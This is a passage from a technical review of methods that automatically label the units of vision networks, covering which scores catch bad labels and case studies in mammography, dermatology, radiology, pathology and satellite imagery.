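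Linear Explanations had the highest simulation score on every set. Bouanani and colleagues point out that this method fits a unit's whole range of activations using estimates of concept presence, which is close to what the simulation score measures. CSP focuses on the images that activate a unit most, so it unsurprisingly does better when the measure is strong activation. The best method depends on whether a user wants a label for a unit's strongest responses or its general behaviour.

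Better candidate labels helped as much as a better scoring method. Bouanani and colleagues added suggestions from InternVL3, which had seen each unit's top images and their contrastive partners. The suggestions raised CLIP-Dissect's mean activation from 38.5% to 42.5%, above CSP's result without them, and raised CSP's to 45.0%. For one unit that responded to scenery with several trees, the suggestion "natural forest setting" produced a mean activation of 25%, compared with 7% for "cedar of Lebanon", which CSP had chosen from a list without that phrase.

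The number of top images mattered less for CLIP-Dissect than for SemanticLens. On ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's mean activation was 32.2% with ten images and 29.6% with a hundred, the number it normally uses. SemanticLens's mean activation fell more, from 29.2% to 24.2%, probably because the method gives every image equal weight.

These comparisons hardly test weak coverage. Two of the four sets consist of features from a CLIP model, so another CLIP-like model probably represents much of what they detect. All four sets also come from experiments on ImageNet's everyday images.

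### Which scores can detect a bad label

The measures disagree, so we need to know which ones to trust. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 of them by deliberately damaging correct labels. They started with units whose correct concept they knew and a record of which inputs showed that concept.

WPMI had mixed results on these two tests. The first deletes half of the marks that indicate the concept is present, which imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. The second randomly doubles the number of marks, which imitates a label that is too broad. A measure passed if the change lowered its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at least 0.001 in more than 90% of cases, both in real networks and in simulations.

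The table shows the percentage of times the score fell in the real networks. Precision, the counterpart of recall, is the share of the label's images that activate the unit.

| Measure | Half the marks deleted | Marks doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 |
| AUC, as CoSy calculates it | 52.8 | 100.0 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8 | 99.3 |
| Intersection over union | 93.6 | 99.8 |
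| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 |

Only five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation failed if half of the images in the sample were top images, because it then behaved more like recall.

Rare concepts cause most of the failures. Take a unit that responds perfectly to a concept found in a fraction $\gamma$ of images, and delete the marks from half of those images. Every image that is still marked activates the unit. Among the unmarked images, a fraction $(\gamma/2)/(1-\gamma/2)$ also activate it, and CoSy's AUC counts each resulting tie as half a success. The score becomes

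$$\mathrm{AUC}=1-\frac12\cdot\frac{\gamma/2}{1-\gamma/2}\approx1-\frac{\gamma}{4}.$$

If one image in a thousand shows the concept, the AUC falls only from 1 to 0.99975 when the label covers half of what the unit detects. The correlation falls from 1 to about 0.71 for any rare concept.

Tests with generated pictures always have incomplete marks, because they treat every control photograph as an example without the concept, although some of the photographs do show it. CoSy's two measures still work despite these gaps, which makes them practical, but for the same reason they can't detect a label that is too narrow. A dog detector labelled "dalmatian" would score very well, because pictures of dalmatians activate it and most control photographs don't.

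The 80% rule that Dalal and colleagues used has the same bias, since it measures precision. (They call it recall because they treat the unit as a classifier of images.) The mean activation on generated pictures also has this bias, which could give CSP an advantage if its labels are narrower. For one unit of ResNet-50, CSP chose "thatch palm" where Linear Explanations chose "palm". The simulation score is a correlation, so it would be lower for "thatch palm" if the unit also responded to other palms.

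Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well the other measures rank correct labels above wrong ones. Averaged over all the set-ups, correlation scored 0.88 out of 1, CoSy's AUC 0.76, the mean activation difference 0.70 and recall 0.67. Most of the units tested were output units or had been trained to represent a named concept, so the order of the measures might differ for ordinary hidden units. The results on rare concepts are more general, because they follow from the formulas.

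One remedy is to combine tests with opposite biases. Generated pictures can measure precision, human ratings of a unit's top images can measure recall, and the F1-score combines the two. "Dalmatian" would then score lower because most of the dog detector's top images show other breeds, and so would "animal", because pictures of flamingos don't activate the unit.

### When the judge has gaps too

A sound measure still requires information about which images show the concept. If that information comes from an image generator or a second CLIP-like model, the evaluation depends on what that model has learned, just as the original label depended on what the labelling model had learned.

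The wrong label "snail" could pass this test for the earlier example of a unit that responds to the spiral arms of galaxies. An image generator can easily draw snails, and their spiral shells may activate the unit. If a researcher then tries the correct label, "spiral arm", a generator that has learned little about galaxies might draw a robot's arm or a curved staircase. The unit would respond weakly, and the correct label would fail the test.

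A second CLIP-like model can make both mistakes on real photographs of galaxies. If it gives "spiral arm" nearly the same estimate for every galaxy, those estimates will hardly correlate with the unit's activations. If it rates spiral galaxies as more snail-like than other galaxies, its estimates for "snail" will correlate positively with the activations. This can happen even if the two models differ, because concepts that are rare in one web collection tend to be rare in others.

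Image generators aren't fully independent of CLIP either. Stable Diffusion XL encodes its prompts with text encoders from CLIP models. CoSy's developers also used CLIP, along with two other measures, to check how closely generated pictures resembled real ones when they chose the prompt. *LINE* (2026) presents a labelling method that generates pictures of possible concepts while searching for a label, then evaluates the label with CoSy, which also generates pictures. If the generators produce the same wrong kind of picture for a word at both stages, the label can score well without being right.

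Search engines find photographs by the words people published near them, so they can return pictures that no generator could draw, and their mistakes are likely to differ from CLIP's. But the pictures may not resemble the target model's training images. In Dalal and colleagues' experiment, most of the displayed crosswalk pictures that failed to activate the crosswalk unit were computer-generated, and one showed mainly sky and a road sign. Such failures count against a label even when it is correct.

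Researchers can use CoSy's test on output units to check an image generator before using it in a specialised field. If the target model has a class called "spiral galaxy", its output unit should respond to generated pictures of spiral galaxies. If it doesn't, a low score for a hidden unit's label is weak evidence that the label is wrong. A specialist can also check whether the 50 pictures generated for a label show the right thing, which takes far less time than annotating a large collection.

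Neither check would show that the label "snail" is wrong, because the generator draws snails correctly. Showing this requires real photographs of spiral and other galaxies, sorted by someone who can tell them apart. If the unit responds much more to the spiral galaxies than to snails, then snails only look similar to what it detects.

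## Case studies in medicine and other specialised fields

*Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, published in September 2025, labels neurons with Mammo-CLIP in an attempt to fill the gap in CLIP's knowledge of mammography. The labels depend on how well Mammo-CLIP connects mammograms to words, which its developers had already measured.

### A labelling model for mammograms

Ghosh, Poynton and colleagues (2024) trained Mammo-CLIP on 25,355 screening mammograms and their radiology reports. They started with an image encoder pretrained on ImageNet and a text encoder pretrained on clinical text, then used contrastive training to match the two. For a second version they added VinDr-Mammo, a public collection of 20,000 mammograms from Vietnam. These images have annotations but no reports, so a radiologist wrote template sentences and the team filled them in from the annotations.

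The table compares two ways of recognising a finding in VinDr-Mammo's test images. In the "words" columns, the model chooses between texts such as "calcification" and "no calcification". In the "examples" columns, a linear classifier learns from the embeddings of labelled images. The scores for calcifications and masses are AUCs, where guessing gives 0.5. The scores for density (how much of the breast is dense tissue) are accuracies over four categories, where guessing gives 0.25.

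| Model | Calcification: words | Examples | Mass: words | Examples | Density: words | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained further on mammograms | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| EfficientNet-B5 with CLIP's loss | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Mammo-CLIP, reports only | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Mammo-CLIP, reports and VinDr-Mammo | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.86 |

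CLIP did badly even after further training on the same mammograms. A linear classifier using its embeddings scored 0.55 for calcifications and 0.49 for masses, so the embeddings contained almost nothing useful for finding either. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the small input of 224 by 224 pixels. Image size can't be the whole explanation, because the EfficientNet in the second row received full-size images and did only a little better. The model in the third row uses the same encoder, images and reports as the second, so its large improvement comes from the training method, which also matches two views of the same breast and two sections of the same report.

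Mammo-CLIP's embeddings separate the findings well, but the model identifies them less accurately from words. For calcifications, it scored 0.96 using examples and 0.62 using words. For density, using words was less accurate than picking a category at random. Adding VinDr-Mammo's template reports raised the word-based score for masses from 0.48 to 0.76, but some of this gain may come from image style, since the test images are from the same collection.

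These scores may understate how well Mammo-CLIP can label units. Both texts in a pair contain the word "calcification", so the scores depend on how the model handles "no", which labelling doesn't require. CLIP-Dissect also pools a hundred images per unit. Even so, density labels from this model should be given little trust.

### The concept list and the runs

*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* uses a list of 763 concepts. Its 369 mammography terms come from BI-RADS (the standard vocabulary for reporting breast images), from VinDr-Mammo's annotations and template reports, and from two radiologists. These terms fall into five categories that follow a radiologist's workflow, from anatomy and location, through findings and interpretations, to follow-up. The other 394 concepts are everyday words for materials, nature, objects and colours. Mammo-CLIP's text encoder was trained on the same template reports, so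 many of the list's terms were in its training data, which is an advantage over terms from a textbook.

The study labelled units in an early, a middle and a late layer of EfficientNet-B5. It counted a concept as learned if its SoftWPMI score for a unit reached the layer's mean. The table lists the main runs and the alternatives, which the paper calls setups A to D.

| Run | Target model learned from | Labelling model | Probe images |
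|---|---|---|---|
| G | ImageNet | Mammo-CLIP's encoders before they learned to match | Mammograms |
| M | Mammograms | Mammo-CLIP | Mammograms |
| Four classifiers | Mammograms, then one diagnostic task each | Mammo-CLIP | Mammograms |
| A | ImageNet | General CLIP | ImageNet |
| B | Mammograms | General CLIP | ImageNet |
| C | ImageNet | As in G | Both |
| D | Mammograms | Mammo-CLIP | Both |

Run M yielded more concepts than run G, both medical and everyday, and mammography terms dominated. Findings and interpretations were consistently among run M's leading categories. The last layer in run G had labels such as "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet". The paper concludes that networks trained on mammograms capture more clinically relevant concepts than networks trained on everyday photographs. That is probably true, but the comparison can't establish it, because both the target model and the labelling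 model differed between the runs.

### What the comparisons can't separate

Run G's odd labels probably reflect its labelling model more than its target. The labelling model's encoders come from before Ghosh and colleagues' contrastive training, so any similarity between a mammogram and "Shih-Tzu" is arbitrary. Run G is therefore a useful control, but it doesn't test general CLIP.

The counting rule also favoured M. When the study compared two runs, it used the higher of their two mean scores as the threshold for both. M had the higher mean in every layer, so G's labels were counted only if they scored above M's mean. A labelling model whose similarities vary little from image to image will give low scores whatever the target has learned.

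M has another advantage because its target is Mammo-CLIP's own image encoder. The units in the last layer feed directly into the embeddings that the procedure compares with words, so some agreement between units and words is built in. Because the target and labelling models share this encoder, M also hardly tests the main danger of weak coverage, which arises when a target model distinguishes two things that the labelling model doesn't.

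Runs A and B use general CLIP, but they also replace the mammograms with 5,000 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. The paper takes the labels' shift towards everyday concepts as evidence that a specialised labelling model is needed to steer labels towards clinical terms, but photographs of dogs and household objects would produce everyday labels with almost any labelling model. Comparing A with B does isolate the effect of the target model, since nothing else changes. As expected, the network trained on ImageNet had higher scores and more concepts on ImageNet's photographs.

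Runs C and D repeat the comparison between G and M with photographs added to the mammograms, and again change both models. D had higher scores, and no category in C passed the threshold.

No run isolates the effect of the labelling model. Such a run would use the mammography-trained target and the mammograms of run M, but replace Mammo-CLIP with general CLIP. There is also no run with the ImageNet-trained target and Mammo-CLIP, which would show how many mammography labels Mammo-CLIP gives to a network that has never processed a mammogram. Neither run would take long, since the study's labelling experiments took about an hour and a half. Radiologists would then need to compare the labels, because scores from two labelling models are on different scales.

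The four classifiers provide a cleaner comparison because the labelling model and probe images stay the same. Each starts as M's target and then trains on one task: density, BI-RADS cancer category, masses or suspicious calcifications. After training on suspicious calcifications, the last layer's labels included seven terms for the shape of calcifications, up from four. The new terms included "eggshell calcification" and "rim-like calcification", which are benign forms, while "amorphous calcification", which can indicate cancer, no longer appeared. The radiologists noted that benign calcifications can be larger and denser, and so easier to see. A network trained to detect suspicious calcifications may also need to recognise benign ones.

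Training on density slightly reduced the number of density concepts in the middle and last layers. The network probably hadn't lost information about density, since it classified density with 86% accuracy. A linear classifier on Mammo-CLIP's original embeddings had already done equally well, so the training had little to add. Mammo-CLIP connects density words to images so poorly that a small change in the number of density labels is hard to interpret.

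### An implant unit and a calcification unit

To find a unit that responds to breast implants, the study used 84 mammograms from Emory University's EMBED collection, 42 of which showed implants. For unit 451 in the last layer of run M, four of the five highest-scoring concepts mentioned implants, and four of the five images that activated the unit most showed implants.

The images alone are weak evidence. Half the probe images contain implants, so a unit that ranked them at random would have at least four implant images in its top five about 18% of the time, and a layer has many units to choose an example from. The concepts add some evidence, but implants are the most obvious difference between the images in this set, so implant terms would probably score well for many units. Comparing the unit's activations on all 42 implant images with those on the other 42 would be a far stronger test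 and require no new data.

Unit 242 is more convincing, because its images came from VinDr-Mammo's general test set. All five top images showed several calcifications, and all five top concepts contained the word "calcification". A radiologist confirmed that three of the concepts ("benign calcification", "benign skin calcification" and "cluster calcification") appeared in the images, but "secretory calcification" did not. No single mammogram can show the fifth concept, "stable calcification", because a calcification is stable only if it looks the same at two dates.

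### Labels that follow a keyword

The study suggests that a phrase's score may depend mainly on one keyword. For example, "peri-implant fluid" was among the implant unit's top concepts. Mammograms don't show fluid around an implant, so the phrase probably scored well because it contains "implant".

A qualifier in a label can also be partly informative even when it isn't literally true. Radiologists write "stable calcification" after comparing a mammogram with an earlier one, and calcifications that haven't changed are often benign. Mammo-CLIP could therefore have learned what such calcifications usually look like. A unit labelled "stable calcification" might respond to that appearance, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the network had compared mammograms from two dates.

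Adding decoys such as "striped calcification" to the concept list can test for keyword effects. If the decoy scores as high as "benign calcification", the word "benign" adds nothing, and it would be safer to shorten the label to "calcification". Radiologists could also mark the terms that require a second date, a second view or another kind of scan, so that the procedure can exclude them from runs on single mammograms.

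The study's list of missed concepts serves as a rough decoy test. Run M learned 298 of the 763 concepts: 240 of the 369 mammography terms (65%) and 58 of the 394 everyday words (15%). After the study removed missed terms that resembled a learned one, 54 distinct missed mammography concepts remained. Of these, 24 belong to ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), including "radial folds" and "subcapsular line", and the procedure was right not to find them. However, it wrongly counted "peri-implant fluid" as learned. Calculating an error rate would require counting all the ultrasound and MRI terms on the list, which is public.

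Six of the other missed concepts involve architectural distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of breast tissue that can indicate cancer. The study suggests that the network may not have learned the concept, because distortions are hard to see and may be rare in the training data. But the term would also score low if Mammo-CLIP doesn't associate it with particular images, or if too few probe images showed a distortion. A linear classifier trained on the network's activations for mammograms with and without distortions could show whether the network distinguishes them.

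### A melanoma detector and its shortcuts

In dermatology, Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens to audit a VGG-16, an older type of convolutional network, that distinguishes melanoma from other skin lesions. The labelling model was WhyLesion-CLIP, a CLIP-like model trained on images of skin lesions. Unlike in run M, the two models were separate, so the VGG-16 could have learned things that the labelling model hadn't.

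Doctors look for melanoma with the ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving). Dreyer and colleagues turned the rule into visible concepts, such as "ragged border" for B and "blue-white veil" for C. Since a single photograph can't show a lesion evolving, they used "crusty surface" for E. They also listed features that shouldn't affect the diagnosis, including hairs, plasters, rulers and reddened skin.

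Write $\vartheta_k$ again for the average embedding of unit $k$'s top image regions, and $V$ for a set of text embeddings for valid concepts. The audit gives each unit the score

$$a_k^{\text{valid}}=\max_{v\in V}\bigl[\cos(v,\vartheta_k)-\cos(t_0,\vartheta_k)\bigr],$$

where $t_0$ is the embedding of an empty text template. A second score does the same for the spurious concepts. A unit with a positive spurious score may be a shortcut, and a person should inspect any unit that matches neither set. The audit also traces each prediction back through the network to estimate how much each unit contributed.

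It found units for "measurement scale bar", "blue coloured band-aid" and "red skin". The band-aid and red-skin units contributed strongly to predictions of "not melanoma", while the scale-bar units contributed slightly more to "melanoma" than to "not melanoma". Dreyer and colleagues then labelled 40 of the 512 units in the second-to-last layer as spurious and switched them off. They also retrained the network after removing images with these artefacts and pasting artificial artefacts onto other images at random, so that the artefacts no longer predicted the diagnosis. Both approaches improved accuracy on images without artefacts, particularly for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

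The tests with artefacts were more informative. Dreyer and colleagues pasted rulers and plasters from real photographs onto clean images, or gave the skin a red tint. Switching off the 40 units barely reduced the network's sensitivity to these changes, whereas retraining reduced it greatly. With the units off, a red tint still lowered accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20%. The labels had correctly identified a kind of shortcut, but not all the units responsible for it. Other units in the layer may respond to redness as well as another feature, and be labelled for that feature.

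These tests support the labels because they measure how the target model's own predictions change, without relying on WhyLesion-CLIP. But they cover only rulers, plasters and redness, which have everyday names. No comparable experiment tested whether the units labelled "blue-white veil" or "irregular streaks" respond to those features. The audit also didn't test general CLIP, so it can't show whether finding a ruler on skin requires a specialised model.

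### Contrastive labels for skin images

Bouanani and colleagues returned to skin lesions in April 2026 to test Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP), their method of subtracting contrastive images. They labelled 64 features of a sparse autoencoder that they had trained on WhyLesion-CLIP's activations. WhyLesion-CLIP was also the labelling model, so the features could hardly distinguish anything that it didn't represent.

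The basic concept list contained only the eight diagnoses in ISIC 2019, a public collection of about 25,000 skin images. Bouanani and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to suggest more specific labels because the open models' suggestions were too generic. GPT-5.2 made one set of suggestions from each feature's top images and another from those images and their contrastive partners.

No image generator was available for this field, so the simulation score was the only measure. The judge was DermLIP, another CLIP-like model for dermatology, which may share some of WhyLesion-CLIP's gaps. The scores in the table have standard errors between 0.02 and 0.03.

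| Method | Eight diagnoses | With suggestions from top images | With suggestions from contrastive images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.215 | 0.228 | 0.229 |
| SemanticLens | 0.183 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| Linear Explanations | 0.140 | 0.129 | 0.185 |
| CSP, full subtraction | 0.122 | 0.181 | 0.216 |
| CSP, half subtraction | 0.167 | 0.216 | 0.253 |

CSP with half subtraction has the highest score, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect is about one standard error, so the ranking of the two is uncertain. Both methods labelled the same 64 features, so a feature-by-feature comparison could detect a smaller difference than these errors suggest.

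The suggestions from contrastive images raised the scores by an average of 35% over the eight diagnoses. The increase was 77% for CSP with full subtraction, which started lowest, but only 6% for CLIP-Dissect, even though CLIP-Dissect assigned a suggested label to 57 of the 64 features. Replacing a diagnosis such as "melanoma" with a more specific description therefore made little difference to how well CLIP-Dissect's labels predicted activations, at least as measured with DermLIP.

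Full subtraction did poorly with the basic list because of the over-projection described earlier. The average similarity between top images and their contrastive partners was 0.96 in the labelling model's embedding, though a dermatologist might consider some of the paired photographs quite different.

Bouanani and colleagues describe two features in detail. One responded to images with hair, which every method labelled "hair shafts present" when the suggested labels came from top images alone. With contrastive images, CSP and SemanticLens chose "dense scalp hairs", while CLIP-Dissect switched to an unrelated label. For the other feature, several methods chose "trichoscopic close-up", a term for magnified images of hair and scalp. With contrastive images, which had the same close-up style, CSP chose "longitudinal nail streaks" instead. Both examples suggest that contrastive images can separate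 a feature from its usual surroundings. Neither feature is a subtle sign of cancer within a lesion, the kind a melanoma audit most needs to identify. No dermatologist rated the labels, although Bouanani and colleagues say that expert assessment is especially important in medicine.

### Naming features in chest X-rays

A medical language model can write labels without a concept list. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *MedSAE* because they found it hard to build a good medical vocabulary. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the image embeddings of MedCLIP, a CLIP-like model for chest X-rays. They then showed MedGemma, Google's medical vision-language model, the images that most activated each feature and asked what those images had in common.

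To check a name, Renzulli and colleagues gave it to MedGemma along with equal numbers of images that did and didn't activate the feature, and asked which images matched. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was above 70% for 21 features with distinct names, compared with only two of MedCLIP's original coordinates. The best feature, at 82%, was named "severe pulmonary edema with significant air trapping and subcutaneous emphysema". Accuracy fell when the names were shuffled between features, so the names carry information about the features.

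The comparison of 21 with 2 exaggerates the benefit of the autoencoder, because it has 8,192 features, 16 times as many as MedCLIP has coordinates. The distributions of accuracy, which don't depend on the number of units, had similar overall shapes, although more of the autoencoder's features had high accuracy. A separate analysis used entropy to measure how widely each unit's correlations spread over medical findings. The average was 2.25 bits for the autoencoder's features and 2.38 for MedCLIP's coordinates, equivalent to equal correlations with 4.8 and 5.2 findings, so the features were only slightly more specific. Some of the spread is unavoidable, because findings such as an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs often occur together.

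The names also overlap, with nine of the 21 mentioning oedema. A name that lists oedema, trapped air and emphysema could pass the test even if the feature responds to cloudy lungs in general, as long as the other images mostly show clear lungs. MedGemma both wrote and judged the names, so it could make the same mistake at both stages. Renzulli and colleagues say that medical experts still need to validate the names.

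In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to name 16,299 features from MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts chest X-ray reports. They gave GPT-4o only the text that accompanied each image, including the radiologist's findings, because other researchers had questioned how reliably GPT-4 models interpret X-rays. The names therefore depend on the radiologist's description, so a feature that responds to something no report mentions can't get the right name.

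GPT-4o then used each name to predict which new examples would activate the feature. Only 288 features (1.8%) had an F1-score above 0.75, while about 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, roughly the level of guessing. The best names described things that reports state explicitly, such as the placement or removal of a chest tube (0.96). A feature that responded to the word "however" in findings scored 0.93. Names tended to be too broad, and even good ones duplicated each other.

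Bouzid and colleagues also tested some names by amplifying a feature inside MAIRA-2 and checking whether the draft report changed to match. This worked for some features, but for others the report changed in unrelated ways or not at all. A matching change is good evidence because it comes from the target model, although a language model still had to judge whether the change matched the name.

### CT and MRI scans

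Labels for features learned from body scans appear more reliable at first. Wesp, Holland and colleagues trained autoencoders on the embeddings of 909,873 CT and MRI images in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (March 2026). The embeddings came from BiomedParse, a biomedical model, and DINOv3, a general-purpose image model. For each model, they selected the 100 features whose most strongly activating images showed the most consistent sets of organs, then used MedGemma to describe those features.

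A second copy of MedGemma then received the same images with five descriptions, one of them correct. It ranked the correct one first for 83 of DINOv3's features and 70 of BiomedParse's, compared with 20 expected from guessing. The test is easier than it sounds for three reasons. The features were the most consistent of several thousand. The first copy of MedGemma had access to written information about each image, including the type of scan, its orientation and the anatomy. The wrong descriptions belonged to randomly chosen features, so a description such as "CT of the abdomen" might appear alongside four descriptions of other body parts.

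Wesp and colleagues also used the same images for naming and judging. The test can't show whether a feature responds to many images that don't fit its description, or fails to respond to many that do. All the scans show normal anatomy, so the results don't indicate how well MedGemma would name features that respond to disease.

DINOv3's features were more consistent and easier to name than BiomedParse's, even though BiomedParse was trained on medical images. A specialised target model therefore doesn't necessarily have clearer units. A poor label may be due to a unit with several meanings or to a gap in the labelling model's knowledge.

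### Pathology and satellite images

The models that CLIP-Dissect would need for pathology already exist. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) describes several CLIP-like models for microscope images of tissue, including PLIP, trained on 208,414 image-caption pairs, and CONCH, trained on more than 1.17 million. But no published study appears to have used one of them to label the units of a pathology network.

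Researchers have instead interpreted units by looking at the images that activate them. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) looked for sparse autoencoder features that respond to how a laboratory scans tissue rather than to the tissue itself. They trained a linear classifier to tell two scanning set-ups apart and selected the features with the largest weights. Removing these features improved predictions of prostate cancer relapse on images from other set-ups. The method needed only a record of where each image came from, so it suits known nuisances such as scanners. No such record exists for a shortcut that nobody suspects, so written labels would be more useful for finding one.

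For satellite images, *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that automatic naming by language models "is not established for Earth observation", so a pixel's meaning has to come from maps of what is on the ground. The study uses sparse features to find subtypes within broad land-cover classes, but says the results are not yet reliable enough for practical use. This caution fits the results for the earlier satellite network, where Describe-and-Dissect labelled two fifths of the last block's units "fishing".

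Maps have an advantage over captions because they record the same kinds of information for every location, whether or not anyone thought it worth mentioning. Astronomers could use a catalogue of galaxy shapes in the same way. To check a unit labelled "snail", they could calculate how strongly its activations correlate with each recorded shape. Like Network Dissection, this method can identify only properties recorded in its reference data.

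### What each remedy needs

The studies use different remedies for weak coverage, and each requires something that a specialised field may lack.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it can fix | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specialised CLIP-like model | Many images with reports or captions, and often a larger image size | Images that general CLIP can't separate, and unfamiliar terms | Weak links to some words, and labels that follow a keyword |
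| An expert concept list | A few specialists and the field's standard vocabulary | Missing terms | The labelling model may not connect the terms to images |
| A model that writes descriptions | A vision-language model that knows the field, or written reports | The need for a fixed list | Invented or overly broad details, and a judge with the same gaps |
| Contrastive images | Similar images that barely activate the unit | Labels for things that merely accompany the concept | Subtraction that removes the concept too |
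| Maps, catalogues or annotations | A record of what each image shows | Errors that come from a pretrained model | Anything nobody recorded |

A list of terms from experts is the easiest remedy to try, and specialists can remove impossible terms at the same time. It can't help when the image encoder fails, as CLIP's did on mammograms, so that field needed a new model. On skin lesions, however, Takeda and Sakai found that the general model SigLIP was only one percentage point less accurate than the medical model MedSigLIP. Better terms and descriptions could plausibly help more there than another image encoder, but nobody has compared the two remedies on the same units.

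Building a specialised model is difficult mainly because of the captions. Mammo-CLIP needed far fewer images than CLIP's 400 million, but they came from a hospital's private records. Its template reports are an easier option for fields with annotated images but few captions. These reports raised the word score for masses considerably but hardly changed the scores for calcifications and density, so a team that uses templates should test each important term separately.

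Annotations can also replace the labelling model. Ghosh and colleagues trained a small network to match the channels of Mammo-CLIP's image encoder with report sentences about a finding, by contrasting images that have the finding with images that don't. They then compared the regions where the matched channels were active with boxes that radiologists had drawn. With a required overlap of 50%, the best version scored 0.37 for masses and 0.17 for calcifications, where 1 is perfect. These scores are low, but they rely on radiologists' marks rather than a second pretrained model. Even a few hundred such boxes, if set aside, would let a team test labels from any of the other methods.
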